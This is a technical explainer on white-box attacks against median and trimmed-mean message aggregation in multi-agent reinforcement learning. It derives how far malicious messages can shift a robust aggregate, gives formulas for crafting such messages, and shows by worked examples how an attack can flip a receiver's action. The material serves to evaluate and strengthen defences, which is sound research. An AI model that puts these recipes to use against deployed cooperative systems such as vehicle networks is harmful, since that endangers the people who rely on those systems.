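# White-box attacks on median and trimmed-mean message aggregation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

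## What is the attack, and what must the attacker know?

Communicative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward while also learning what to tell one another. Messages matter most when each agent sees only a small part of its surroundings. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, simulated a road junction where each car could see only the 3 × 3 block of grid cells around it. With the simplest of their networks, a collision occurred in 20.6% of runs when the cars could not communicate and in 2.2% when they could.

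Agents that act on each other's messages can be misled by false ones. One precaution is to pool the incoming messages with a robust aggregator, such as the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, whose output stays bounded when a minority of the messages are arbitrary. In the white-box attack examined here, the attacker knows both the pooling rule and the receiver policy, which is the trained function that turns an agent's own observation and the pooled messages into an action. The attacker uses this knowledge to write messages that change the receiver's action.

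### One time step

In CommNet, the model of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, agent $j$ begins a time step by passing its observation through a neural network, which yields a vector $h_j$ (50 numbers in the junction task). The agent broadcasts that vector. It then takes the plain mean of the vectors from the other $J-1$ agents,

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'},$$

and a further network turns $h_j$ and $c_j$ into a probability for each available action, which at the junction means moving forward or braking. Nobody assigns a meaning to the coordinates of the message; training settles that. CommNet can also repeat the exchange before the agent acts.

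A receiver with observation $o$ gets $n$ messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$. An aggregator combines them into one vector $z$, the aggregate. The receiver policy gives each action $a$ a score $Q(o, z, a)$, and the receiver takes the action with the highest score. The attacker can influence that choice only by changing $z$.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The plain mean offers no protection at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if a rule adds up the messages with fixed non-zero weights, a single sender can force its output to any vector $U$. For the mean of $n$ messages the malicious sender transmits

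$$m_n = nU - (m_1 + \dots + m_{n-1}),$$

so that the other messages cancel and $U$ remains. Suppose three honest messages carry the values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in some coordinate. A fourth message carrying 39.7 brings the mean to exactly 10. A sender who cannot see the honest values can still drag the mean as far as it likes, but cannot place it exactly.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, gave formal definitions of the two robust rules for a different purpose, the training of one model across many machines, some of which may send arbitrary vectors. Both rules treat each coordinate separately. Sort the $n$ received values in a coordinate as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$. The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest and averages the rest:

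$$\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{r=b+1}^{n-b} x_{(r)}.$$

For odd $n$, trimming as much as possible leaves one value, and the trimmed mean becomes the median.

An example in *Fall of Empires* (2019) adds two malicious values, −4 and −2, to the three honest ones above. The mean of all five is −1.14. The trimmed mean with $b=1$ drops −4 and 0.3 and is about −0.67. The median is −0.1, which is an honest value but has the opposite sign to the honest mean of 0.1, so the attack partly succeeds even against the median.

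The middle figure also shows why the trimming level matters. With two malicious values and $b=1$, trimming removes only one of them. If −4 and −2 are changed to −4,000 and −2,000, the trimmed mean falls to about −667. The rule is robust only if $b$ is at least the number of malicious messages, as Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) also state in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The next section covers how far the attacker can push the output when this condition holds.

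### The threat model

The receiver gets $n$ messages, of which $f < n/2$ are malicious. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) set the same limit in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. In a team of $N$ agents, the attacker may rewrite fewer than half of the $N-1$ messages that a victim receives at each step, and the victim does not know which ones. The attack begins only after deployment, when the policies are frozen, so the attacker cannot corrupt what the agents learn.

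Some papers also limit how far a malicious message may depart from the original, because a small change is harder to detect. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) allows each number in a message to change by at most 0.1. But a robust aggregator is supposed to withstand arbitrary values, so the natural attacker to test it against is one who may send anything the message format permits.

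The attacker can get a malicious message to the receiver in two main ways, by taking over a teammate and changing what it sends or by altering teammates' messages in transit. Sun and colleagues point out that encryption hinders the second method but not the first, since a hacked agent alters its message before encrypting it. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) treat the injection of entirely new messages as a separate kind of attack. When the receiver takes a median or trimmed mean, an altered message replaces an honest value, while an injected one leaves all the honest values in and raises $n$.

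Attacks also differ in who receives the altered messages, which can be one agent (a single-victim attack) or the whole team (a broadcast attack). In a broadcast attack, the same vector must work on receivers with different observations. In a CommNet-style team, it must also work on slightly different pools of messages, because each agent leaves its own message out of the average. A single-victim attacker has an easier problem, but needs a way to send one agent a message that the others do not receive.

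The threat model here allows the attacker to plan several malicious messages jointly. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues also let malicious participants collude. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that they do not, in order to stay covert. Tu and colleagues found that joint planning did more damage in a perception task without reinforcement learning, in which simulated vehicles share what their sensors pick up. With four vehicles and no attack, average precision in detecting objects was 89.9 out of 100. Two attackers working separately cut it to 39.0, and two who optimised their messages jointly cut it to 28.3.

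### Fixed, adaptive and white-box

In a fixed attack, the attacker ignores the defence when choosing messages, which may be random vectors, extreme values, or the honest messages in shuffled order. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the messages against the specific defence in use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were shaped by earlier defences and may fail against a new one for incidental reasons.

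A white-box attacker, in the full sense of the term, knows the model's architecture and weights, including the defence. Papers have used the term loosely. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) complained that many papers claim white-box security only against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Sun and colleagues use the term in one place for an attacker who knows the victim's policy and in another for one who knows the victim's reward. The term describes what the attacker knows, not how the attacker uses it, so an adaptive attack need not be white-box. An attacker can learn effective messages by trial and error from rewards alone, without seeing the weights.

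For an attack through an aggregator, it helps to split white-box knowledge into three parts, because an attacker may well have one without the others.

The first part is the receiver's weights, which may be the hardest part for an outsider to obtain. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that graphics processors in edge devices leak network weights, but an attack of that sort needs access to the hardware. An attacker who has captured a teammate already has a copy of the receiver's weights if all agents run the same network, as they do in CommNet and as Tu and colleagues assume.

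An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network, craft messages against it, and try them on the real one. Tu and colleagues tested this with two vehicles, one of them the attacker. The white-box attack cut average precision from 82.2 to 7.6. Using a substitute with the same architecture and training data barely lowered it (to 81.3), because separately trained networks learn to encode messages differently. When the attacker used intercepted messages to align the two encodings, precision fell to 72.5. The white-box attack was still far more effective, but these results come from object detection and from a system that averaged messages.

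The second part is the aggregation rule and its trimming level, $b$. A captured agent contains both, and a designer may publish the rule anyway. The attacker could also guess $b$, since with nine messages it can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Implementation details can still matter. When the number of messages is even, Fang and colleagues take the median as the average of the two middle values, whereas the formula in Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, takes the lower one. For the values −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 39.7, the first method gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.1, a difference that could change which action an agent takes.

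The third part is the honest messages of the current step, which are difficult to obtain in time. *On the Round Complexity of Randomized Byzantine Agreement* (2019) defines a rushing adversary, a term from distributed computing, as one that sees what the honest parties send in the current round before choosing its own messages. A non-rushing adversary knows only earlier rounds. A captured teammate receives the honest messages anyway, but if all messages arrive at the same moment, it receives them too late to use. To rush, the attacker must listen to the channel, read the messages on it and send its own before the receiver aggregates them.

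European vehicles send cooperative awareness messages one to ten times a second, according to 5GAA's *Privacy by Design V2X* (2020), so an attacker has at most 0.1 to 1 second between messages to compute a perturbation. The computation need not take long. Tu and colleagues obtained the vehicle results above with one optimisation step per sensor frame, starting each time from the previous frame's perturbation.

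An attacker who cannot see the honest messages before sending its own has to estimate them. Fang and colleagues compared attackers with and without this knowledge in federated learning, where many devices train one model and a server pools their updates. The attackers controlled 20 of 100 devices and knew the pooling rule. With a simple classifier of handwritten digits and a trimmed mean, the attack raised the error rate from 0.12 to 0.23 when the attackers had to infer the honest updates from their own devices' data, and to 0.52 when they knew them. With the median, the error rate rose from 0.13 to 0.19 and 0.29, respectively. These are attacks on training, so the figures do not carry over to frozen policies, but they suggest that knowing the honest messages would help an attacker there too.

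The three parts together do not fully determine the action, because the receiver's policy also depends on its own observation. In CommNet's basic form, the receiver broadcasts the same vector $h_j$ that its next layer combines with the mean, so an attacker who has the weights and hears every broadcast can compute the receiver's action probabilities exactly. In other designs, the attacker would have to see or estimate the observation separately.

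### Is white-box access realistic?

Xue and colleagues studied black-box attackers, who have no information about the network under attack, because they considered the white-box setting "too idealistic". Tu and colleagues also say that a victim's weights are difficult to obtain in practice. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) compares a fully white-box attack to an insider threat and recommends testing it against a defence that looks for both the insider and the attack.

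The usual justification for a white-box test is that it measures the worst case a defence must survive, even if no one expects to meet it. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay safe when everything about its design is public. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not always true. They add that searching for the worst input can reveal rare failures that matter even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a search may find it directly. Standen and colleagues assume full white-box knowledge in order to explore the worst case.

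The reply is strong for the weights and the aggregation rule. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. Trained weights are not easy to replace, because replacing them means retraining the team. The objection is also much weaker when the attacker has taken over a teammate, as in the scenario Xue and colleagues study, because if the agents share parameters, that attacker already has the weights.

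Kerckhoffs' principle alone does not justify assuming that the attacker can read the honest messages of the current step, because those messages are data rather than part of the system's design, and an encryption key that protects them is easy to change. The assumption is justified because the guarantee of a robust aggregator covers any malicious messages, including ones chosen with full knowledge of the honest ones. A test with a less informed attacker checks a weaker guarantee. It may still be a better guide to what will happen in deployment, and a successful white-box attack is not evidence that a real attacker could mount it.

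### Two goals

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule and the honest messages can shift the aggregate a long way. Fang and colleagues had their attackers move the pooled update as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. That goal makes sense in model training, where the shifts accumulate over many rounds, but a frozen policy's weights don't change. At a given step, the attack's effect depends on the action margin, which is the receiver's score for its preferred action minus its score for a rival. The action changes only when this margin turns negative. To target the margin, the attacker also needs the receiver's weights or a good substitute for them.

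The five-number example shows how the two goals differ. The median of the three honest values is 0.1. Suppose a car drives on when the aggregate is above zero and brakes when it is below. Two very low malicious values pull the median down to −0.1, and two very high ones push it up to 0.3. Both shifts are 0.2, but only the downward one makes the car brake. If the car braked only below −0.5, no pair of malicious values could make it brake, because the median stays within the range of the honest values while they are in the majority.

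## How far can a few malicious messages move a median or trimmed mean?

The median stays within the range of the honest values, and an attacker can often move it through only part of that range. The exact limits follow from the definitions of the two aggregators.

### One coordinate

In a single coordinate, the receiver gets $n$ values, of which $f$ are malicious and $h = n - f$ are honest. Let $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(h)}$ be the sorted honest values. These subscripts rank only the honest values, whereas those in the definition of the trimmed mean ranked all received values.

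Suppose the receiver takes the median of $n = 2m+1$ values, of which $f \le m$ are malicious. The median is the $(m+1)$-th smallest value. At least $m+1$ honest values are no greater than $x_{(m+1)}$, so the median cannot exceed $x_{(m+1)}$, whatever the attacker sends. At most $m-f$ honest values lie below $x_{(m+1-f)}$. Even if all $f$ malicious values also lie below it, the total is at most $m$, so the median cannot be less than $x_{(m+1-f)}$.

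The attacker reaches the upper limit by sending $f$ very high values and the lower limit by sending $f$ very low ones. To produce some value $v$ between the limits, it sends $v$ itself $f$ times. At least $m+1$ of the received values are then no greater than $v$, and at least $m+1$ are no smaller, which makes $v$ the median. The reachable interval is therefore

$$[\,x_{(m+1-f)},\; x_{(m+1)}\,].$$

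With nine messages, one attacker can set the median anywhere between the fourth and fifth smallest of the eight honest values. Two attackers can set it anywhere from the third to the fifth smallest of seven honest values, and four can set it anywhere within the range of the five honest values.

For a trimmed mean with $b \ge f$, the limits are averages of honest values:

$$L = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b-f+1}^{h-b} x_{(i)}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{h-b+f} x_{(i)}.$$

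Raising any one input never lowers a trimmed mean, so the output is lowest when every malicious value is very low. Trimming then removes all $f$ malicious values, along with the $b-f$ lowest and the $b$ highest honest values, and the average of the remaining honest values is $L$. The same argument with very high values gives $U$. If all $f$ malicious messages carry the same value and the attacker raises it gradually, the trimmed mean moves continuously from $L$ to $U$, so it takes every value in between.

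Suppose the honest values are 1, 2, 4 and 9 and there is one attacker, so $n=5$. The attacker can move the median anywhere in $[2, 4]$. The trimmed mean with $b=1$ drops one value at each end, but the attacker can still move it anywhere from $(1+2+4)/3 = 7/3$ to $(2+4+9)/3 = 5$, which is above three of the four honest values.

Subtracting $L$ from $U$ gives the width of the trimmed mean's interval:

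$$U - L = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=1}^{f}\bigl(x_{(h-b+i)} - x_{(b-f+i)}\bigr).$$

This width is at most $f/(n-2b)$ times the range of the honest values. In the example it is $(9-1)/3 = 8/3$, compared with 2 for the median. The trimmed mean is sometimes the tighter rule. If the honest values are −1, −1, 1 and 1, one attacker can put the median anywhere in $[-1, 1]$ but can move the trimmed mean only within $[-1/3, 1/3]$. The median's interval depends on the gaps in the middle of the honest values, so it is wide when a team's messages split into two separate groups. The trimmed mean's interval depends more on the values further out.

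Both intervals shrink to a point when the honest values agree, so the attacker's influence comes entirely from disagreement among honest agents. Agents that see different parts of their surroundings have good reason to disagree, and the median can discard information that only one of them has. If three honest agents send 0 and a fourth, the only one to see a hazard, sends 10, one attacker cannot move the median from 0. This prevents the attacker from faking a warning, but it also means the real warning is lost.

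The attacker also doesn't need to send outliers. It can produce every aggregate in the trimmed mean's interval with values between $x_{(b-f+1)}$ and $x_{(h-b+f)}$, and every reachable median with values inside the median's reachable interval. A filter that discards values outside the honest range would therefore not reduce the range of aggregates the attacker can produce.

In some designs, the receiver trims only its neighbours' values, then averages the rest with its own. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes a trimmed mean of this kind for decentralised optimisation. Including the receiver's own value in the average multiplies the width of the interval by $(n-2b)/(n-2b+1)$. If that value is 3 in the example, the interval becomes $[2.5, 4.5]$.

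### Several coordinates

Because both aggregators work coordinate by coordinate, the attacker can pick a reachable value for every coordinate, work out the malicious values that produce it, and assemble these into $f$ vectors. No choice in one coordinate restricts the choice in another, so the reachable set is a box:

$$B = [L_1, U_1] \times \dots \times [L_d, U_d].$$

Small shifts in each coordinate can add up to a larger shift in the whole aggregated message. If the attacker can move each of the $d$ coordinates within an interval of width $w$, these intervals form a box whose opposite corners are $w\sqrt{d}$ apart, or about $7.1w$ for the 50-number messages in CommNet's junction task. That box has $2^{50}$ corners, or about $10^{15}$. Finding a harmful point in the box is a separate problem that depends on the receiver policy.

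*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) calls the product of the honest ranges in all coordinates the "trusted hyperbox". The reachable box always lies inside it, and the two are identical for a median of an odd number of messages when attackers are the largest possible minority. The receiver cannot compute the trusted hyperbox because it does not know which messages are honest. It can compute a smaller box that is certain to lie inside by dropping, from each end of each coordinate, as many values as there could be malicious messages.

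A point inside the trusted hyperbox need not resemble any honest message. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), whose coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0). The coordinates of each input sum to 1 and those of the median sum to 0, so the median lies outside the convex hull of the inputs, the set of all their weighted averages. This example involves no attacker, but an attacker can deliberately look for such combinations by pairing a low value in one coordinate with a high value in another that no honest agent would send together.

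The box also depends on the choice of axes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that rotating the points (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1) by 45 degrees and then taking the coordinate-wise median gives a different point from taking the median first and then rotating it. The attacker's box can therefore differ between two teams that have learned to exchange the same information, if one team's code is a rotated version of the other's.

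Some message formats leave the attacker with less than the full box:

- **Discrete messages.** Suppose each message must contain a single 1 and otherwise 0s, and of four honest agents two choose option A and two choose option B. With a median, one attacker can set either coordinate to 1, but cannot set both, because its own message has only one 1 to give. If it chooses a third option, both coordinates become 0.
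- **Physical checks.** If a message contains a position and a speed and the receiver rejects impossible pairs, the attacker can no longer choose the two numbers independently.
- **Limits on change.** If each number may differ from the original by at most some fixed amount, the reachable set is still a box, but it may be smaller. Its lower corner is the aggregate when the attacker lowers every malicious value as far as allowed, and its upper corner is the aggregate when it raises them all.

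A simple limit on the size of the numbers does not help, because the attacker needs only values within the honest range. If the agents exchange messages several times before acting, the derivation applies to each exchange separately, and earlier attacks may already have affected the honest messages in later exchanges.

### Computing the malicious messages

When the aggregator takes the median of an odd number of messages, the attacker can set all $f$ malicious messages to the aggregate it wants. If that target lies in the box, the aggregate equals it. Otherwise, each coordinate outside its interval stops at the nearer end, so the aggregate is the point in the box closest to the target. The attacker can do this without seeing the honest messages, but needs to see them to know where the box is.

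When the number of messages is even, $n = 2m$, how far the median can move depends on whether the receiver takes the lower of the two middle values or their midpoint. If it takes the lower one, the reachable interval is $[x_{(m-f)}, x_{(m)}]$, and the attacker can still reach any target in it by sending that target.

The midpoint is a trimmed mean with $b = m-1$, so its interval runs from the average of $x_{(m-f)}$ and $x_{(m-f+1)}$ to the average of $x_{(m)}$ and $x_{(m+1)}$. A single attacker now has to overshoot. The honest median $x_{(m)}$ occupies one of the two middle places, so to obtain $z$ the attacker sends

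$$v = 2z - x_{(m)}.$$

Two or more attackers can reach a target $z$ between $x_{(m+1-f)}$ and $x_{(m)}$ by all sending $z$. If the target is above that range, they all send $2z - x_{(m)}$, and if it is below, they all send $2z - x_{(m+1-f)}$.

With honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, one attacker can move the median anywhere in $[0, 0.2]$ under the midpoint rule and anywhere in $[-0.1, 0.1]$ under the lower-value rule. If a car brakes when the median is below zero, the attacker can make it brake only under the lower-value rule.

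For a trimmed mean and one attacker, let $S$ be the sum of the honest values from $x_{(b+1)}$ to $x_{(h-b)}$, which survive the trimming whatever the attacker sends. The attacker obtains $z$ by sending

$$v = (n-2b)\,z - S.$$

In the example with 1, 2, 4 and 9, $S = 6$ and $v = 3z - 6$. To reach a target of 4.5, the attacker must send 7.5, because sending 4.5 would produce only 3.5. When several attackers send the same value, the trimmed mean is linear in that value between neighbouring honest values. The attacker can therefore compute the trimmed mean at each honest value, find the two results on either side of the target, and interpolate to get the value to send.

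An attacker thus needs to know the honest values of the current step to hit an intermediate target exactly through a trimmed mean, but can reach a corner of the box just by sending a sufficiently extreme value in each coordinate. An attacker who cannot listen to the channel can therefore still push each coordinate of the aggregate as far as it will go in a chosen direction, without knowing where it will end up.

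### What the breakdown point promises

Statisticians often summarise robustness by the breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define the finite-sample version as the smallest fraction of values whose replacement can push the output arbitrarily far. For the median of $n$ values it is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, which is 3/5 for five messages. For a trimmed mean it is $(b+1)/n$, or 2/5 for five messages with $b=1$, and for the plain mean it is $1/n$. The online text *Robust estimators* instead uses the largest fraction that cannot cause unbounded change, which gives 2/5 for the median of five messages.

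Under either definition, the breakdown point shows only whether the change is finite. If the honest values are 1, 2, 4 and 9,000, one attacker can raise the trimmed mean to 3,002, yet the breakdown point does not change. If the honest values are 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, the attacker can put the median anywhere from 0 to 1,000. *Robust estimators* separately defines the maximum change, which is what matters to a receiver because even a small change can alter its action.

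The breakdown point is even less informative when the message format is bounded. Davies and Gather's definition requires possible outputs that are arbitrarily far apart, so no rule, not even the plain mean, can break down if every number must lie between −1 and 1. An attacker can still move some rules further than others, and can sometimes move the robust rules further than the plain mean. If the honest values are −1, −1, 1 and 1 and one attacker must also stay within the limits, the attacker can move the plain mean within an interval of width 0.4, the trimmed mean within 0.67 and the median within 2.

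Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found a related effect in training. Ten agents learned to classify handwritten digits, each holding images of a single digit, and one of them had falsified labels. On one of the two communication networks shown, a weighted mean was more accurate than all five robust aggregators. As in the example with −1 and 1, the honest updates differed greatly and the malicious update could stray only so far, here because only labels were falsified. However, learning accumulates over many steps, so the accuracies are not direct evidence about a frozen policy.

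Peng and colleagues define a robust aggregator by a condition that is more informative than the breakdown point. The output must differ from some weighted average of the honest inputs by at most $\rho$ times the honest spread. For the trimmed mean, $\rho$ is of order $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the largest malicious fraction among any honest agent's neighbours. The width formula above has the same form, since its factor $f/(n-2b)$ equals $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when $b=f$ and $\delta=f/n$.

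### Strategic voting with medians

Economists studied a similar problem in voting long before machine learning researchers did. A group of voters must choose a point on a line. Each voter has a favourite point and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting their favourite. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that every strategyproof rule that is also efficient and treats voters alike amounts to adding some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of voters, and taking the median of all the ballots.

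When the number of messages is odd, a sender brings the median as close as it can to its target by sending the target itself. This makes the median strategyproof and also trivial to invert. The trimmed mean is not strategyproof, since the sender who wanted 4.5 had to send 7.5. The midpoint median for even $n$ is not strategyproof either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a voter who wants 0, when the only other ballot is 1, can get it by reporting −1.

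Strategyproofness does not protect the receiver from a malicious sender. It removes the incentive to exaggerate, which is useful when voters have legitimate preferences, but a malicious sender's true preference is already harmful. A strategyproof rule only spares this attacker from having to compute an exaggerated message.

Moulin's fixed ballots could limit the attacker's influence. If the receiver adds two fixed values of 3 to the honest values 1, 2, 4 and 9, one attacker can no longer move the median from 3. The honest messages also lose influence, so a team would have to find out whether it can still cooperate under such a rule.

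With several coordinates, the coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. Suppose the honest messages are (−1,−1), (0,0) and (1,1), and two further senders want (10,−1) and (−1,10). If both send their true targets, the median is (0,0), but if both send (1,1), it moves to (1,1), which is closer to each target. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2018) proves that in two or more dimensions with Euclidean distance, a deterministic rule that respects unanimity is group-strategyproof only if it always returns the message of one fixed participant. When attackers share a single target, they have no differing goals to trade off, and sending the target $f$ times is still their best choice against the median of an odd number of messages.

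A receiver could also keep the axes secret. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, analyses a rule for points in a plane that picks a random rotation, takes the median along the rotated axes, and rotates the result back. The rule is strategyproof for each rotation. Song studies its efficiency and does not consider attacks. An attacker who does not know the rotation cannot aim for a particular corner of the box, but a target that lies in the box under every rotation is as easy to hit as when the axes are known.

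### The geometric median

The geometric median, another common robust aggregator, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a balance of forces in which every message pulls the output towards itself with a force of 1, however far away it is. One malicious message can therefore balance an honest pull of at most 1. With $f$ attackers, the reachable set is the set of points where the honest pulls add up to a force of at most $f$, which is not a box.

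With honest messages at the four corners of a square, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, one attacker can move the coordinate-wise median to any point of the square, including (1,1). By the force condition, it can move the geometric median no further than about (0.58, 0.58) towards that corner and about (0.62, 0) along the horizontal axis. Against the geometric median, the attacker has one unit of force to divide among all coordinates, whereas it can push each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median to its limit independently.

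For larger minorities, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a bound that holds in any number of dimensions. The output stays within a ball around the geometric median of the honest messages. With $f$ attackers and $h$ honest messages, the ball's radius is the distance to the furthest honest message multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1-f^2/h^2}$. That factor is about 1.03 for one attacker among five messages and 1.34 for two.

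If the honest messages do not all lie on one line, an attacker can move the geometric median to any reachable point by sending that point, as with the odd-sized median. Choosing the best message is harder when the target is outside the reachable set. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a message directly away from the geometric median leaves the output unchanged. Only the message's direction from the output therefore matters, and the direction of the target is not always the best one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that for any factor, there are honest messages and a target for which a well-chosen false message brings the output closer to the target, by more than that factor, than sending the target itself would.

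## Why is changing the action different from shifting the aggregate?

An attacker who can place the aggregate anywhere in the reachable box still has to choose a point. The point furthest from the clean aggregate, which is what the receiver would have computed without the attack, may leave the receiver's action unchanged even when a much closer point would change it.

### Two objectives

Let $z_0$ be the clean aggregate and $B$ the reachable box. An attacker who wants the largest shift solves

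$$\max_{z \in B} \lVert z - z_0 \rVert.$$

This takes no knowledge of the receiver policy. In each coordinate, the attacker picks whichever end of the interval lies further from $z_0$. An attacker who wants the receiver to drop its preferred action $a^*$ for a rival $a$ minimises the action margin instead:

$$\min_{z \in B} g(z), \qquad g(z) = Q(o, z, a^*) - Q(o, z, a).$$

The attack succeeds if this minimum is negative.

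Maximising the distance suits attacks on training, where even small shifts add up. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when agents exchange parameters during training, malicious values that survive trimming can still introduce a systematic bias.

When the aggregate has a single coordinate, changing the action and shifting the aggregate are nearly the same objective, because the attacker can only push up or down. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tested ten agents that pooled their probability estimates, some of which always reported low values to suppress detections. These attackers needed to know only that low values cause missed detections. With a median, the share of positive cases missed rose from 12.4% with no attackers to 15.2% with one and 27.6% with three. With a trimmed mean, it rose from 13.0%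 with no attackers to 15.8% with one and 31.4% with three.

The aggregate constrains the action even more directly when agents pool recommended actions instead of messages. In *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026), each agent recommends one of several ranked interventions, and the median recommendation always lies within the range of the honest ones. Taking the median of message vectors does not guarantee this for the resulting action, as the example below shows.

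### The worst case for a linear margin

Suppose the margin is linear in the aggregate:

$$g(z) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i.$$

Here $\beta$ collects everything that does not depend on the messages, and $w_i$ is the weight of coordinate $i$ in the preferred action's score minus its weight in the rival's score. Each coordinate contributes a separate term and the attacker can choose each one independently, so the attacker picks the lower end $L_i$ where $w_i$ is positive and the upper end $U_i$ where $w_i$ is negative.

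Let $c_i$ be the midpoint of the interval and $r_i = (U_i - L_i)/2$ its half-width. The smallest possible value of $w_i z_i$ is $w_i c_i - |w_i| r_i$, and adding up the coordinates gives

$$\min_{z \in B} g(z) = g(c) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|\, r_i.$$

The worst case is the clean margin minus a sum over coordinates, where each term is the size of the weight times the distance from the clean value to the end of the interval the attacker wants. When the clean aggregate is at the centre of the box, $g(c)$ is the clean margin and each distance is the half-width $r_i$.

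Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the special case in which every coordinate may change by the same amount $\epsilon$. The attacker can then lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In their test on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) gives the version with a separate half-width for each coordinate, to bound the output of one layer of a neural network.

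### An example with three coordinates

A receiver takes the coordinate-wise median of five messages, one of them malicious. The four honest messages are (−5, −2, −2), (−3, −1, −1), (3, 1, 1) and (5, 2, 2). If the fifth sender were honest, it would send (0, 0, 0), and the median would be (0, 0, 0) as well. The margin is

$$g(z) = 1 + 0.1 z_1 + z_2 - z_3,$$

so the clean margin is 1. The attacker can move the first coordinate anywhere in $[-3, 3]$ and the other two anywhere in $[-1, 1]$. Some of its options are:

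| Malicious message | Aggregate | Distance moved | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high values everywhere | (3, 1, 1) | 3.32 | 1.3 | unchanged |
| Very low values everywhere | (−3, −1, −1) | 3.32 | 0.7 | unchanged |
| (−3, −1, 1) | (−3, −1, 1) | 3.32 | −1.3 | changed |
| (−0.05, −0.5, 0.5) | (−0.05, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | −0.005 | changed |

The formula gives the same worst case as the third row, $1 - (0.1 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1) = -1.3$.

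Sending very high values everywhere moves the aggregate as far as possible but strengthens the receiver's preference for its original action. The first coordinate accounts for most of the distance but has little weight in the decision, and the effects of the other two on the decision cancel out. To change the action, the attacker has to push the second coordinate down and the third up. Of the box's eight corners, one for each pattern of high and low values, only the two with $z_2 = -1$ and $z_3 = 1$ change the action. All eight are equally far from the clean aggregate, so an attacker who maximises distance has no reason to prefer those two.

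A small change to the honest values can make the distance objective fail completely. If the second coordinate of the third honest message is 1.1 instead of 1, the furthest points all have $z_2 = 1.1$, and the margin at those points is at least 0.8. The action-directed attacker can still reach a margin of −1.3.

If the aggregate equaled any one of the four honest messages, the margin would be between 0.5 and 1.5 and the action would not change. The successful attack combines a low second coordinate with a high third coordinate, although the two are equal in every honest message.

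The trimmed mean with $b=1$ does not prevent the attack either. The half-widths are then 5/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the worst-case margin is −0.5.

### Why a small shift is no evidence of safety

For a linear margin, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest shift that makes two scores equal. Its length is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, which is $1/\sqrt{2.01} \approx 0.705$ in the example. Any longer shift in the same direction changes the action. The shifts in the first two rows of the table are nearly five times as long as this minimum but don't change the action.

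A test that measures only how far the aggregate moved cannot show that a receiver is safe, because a shift of the same size can leave the action unchanged or be more than enough to change it, depending on the shift's direction and the receiver's weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the shift needed to change the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, averaged about 0.2% of the length of the image vector.

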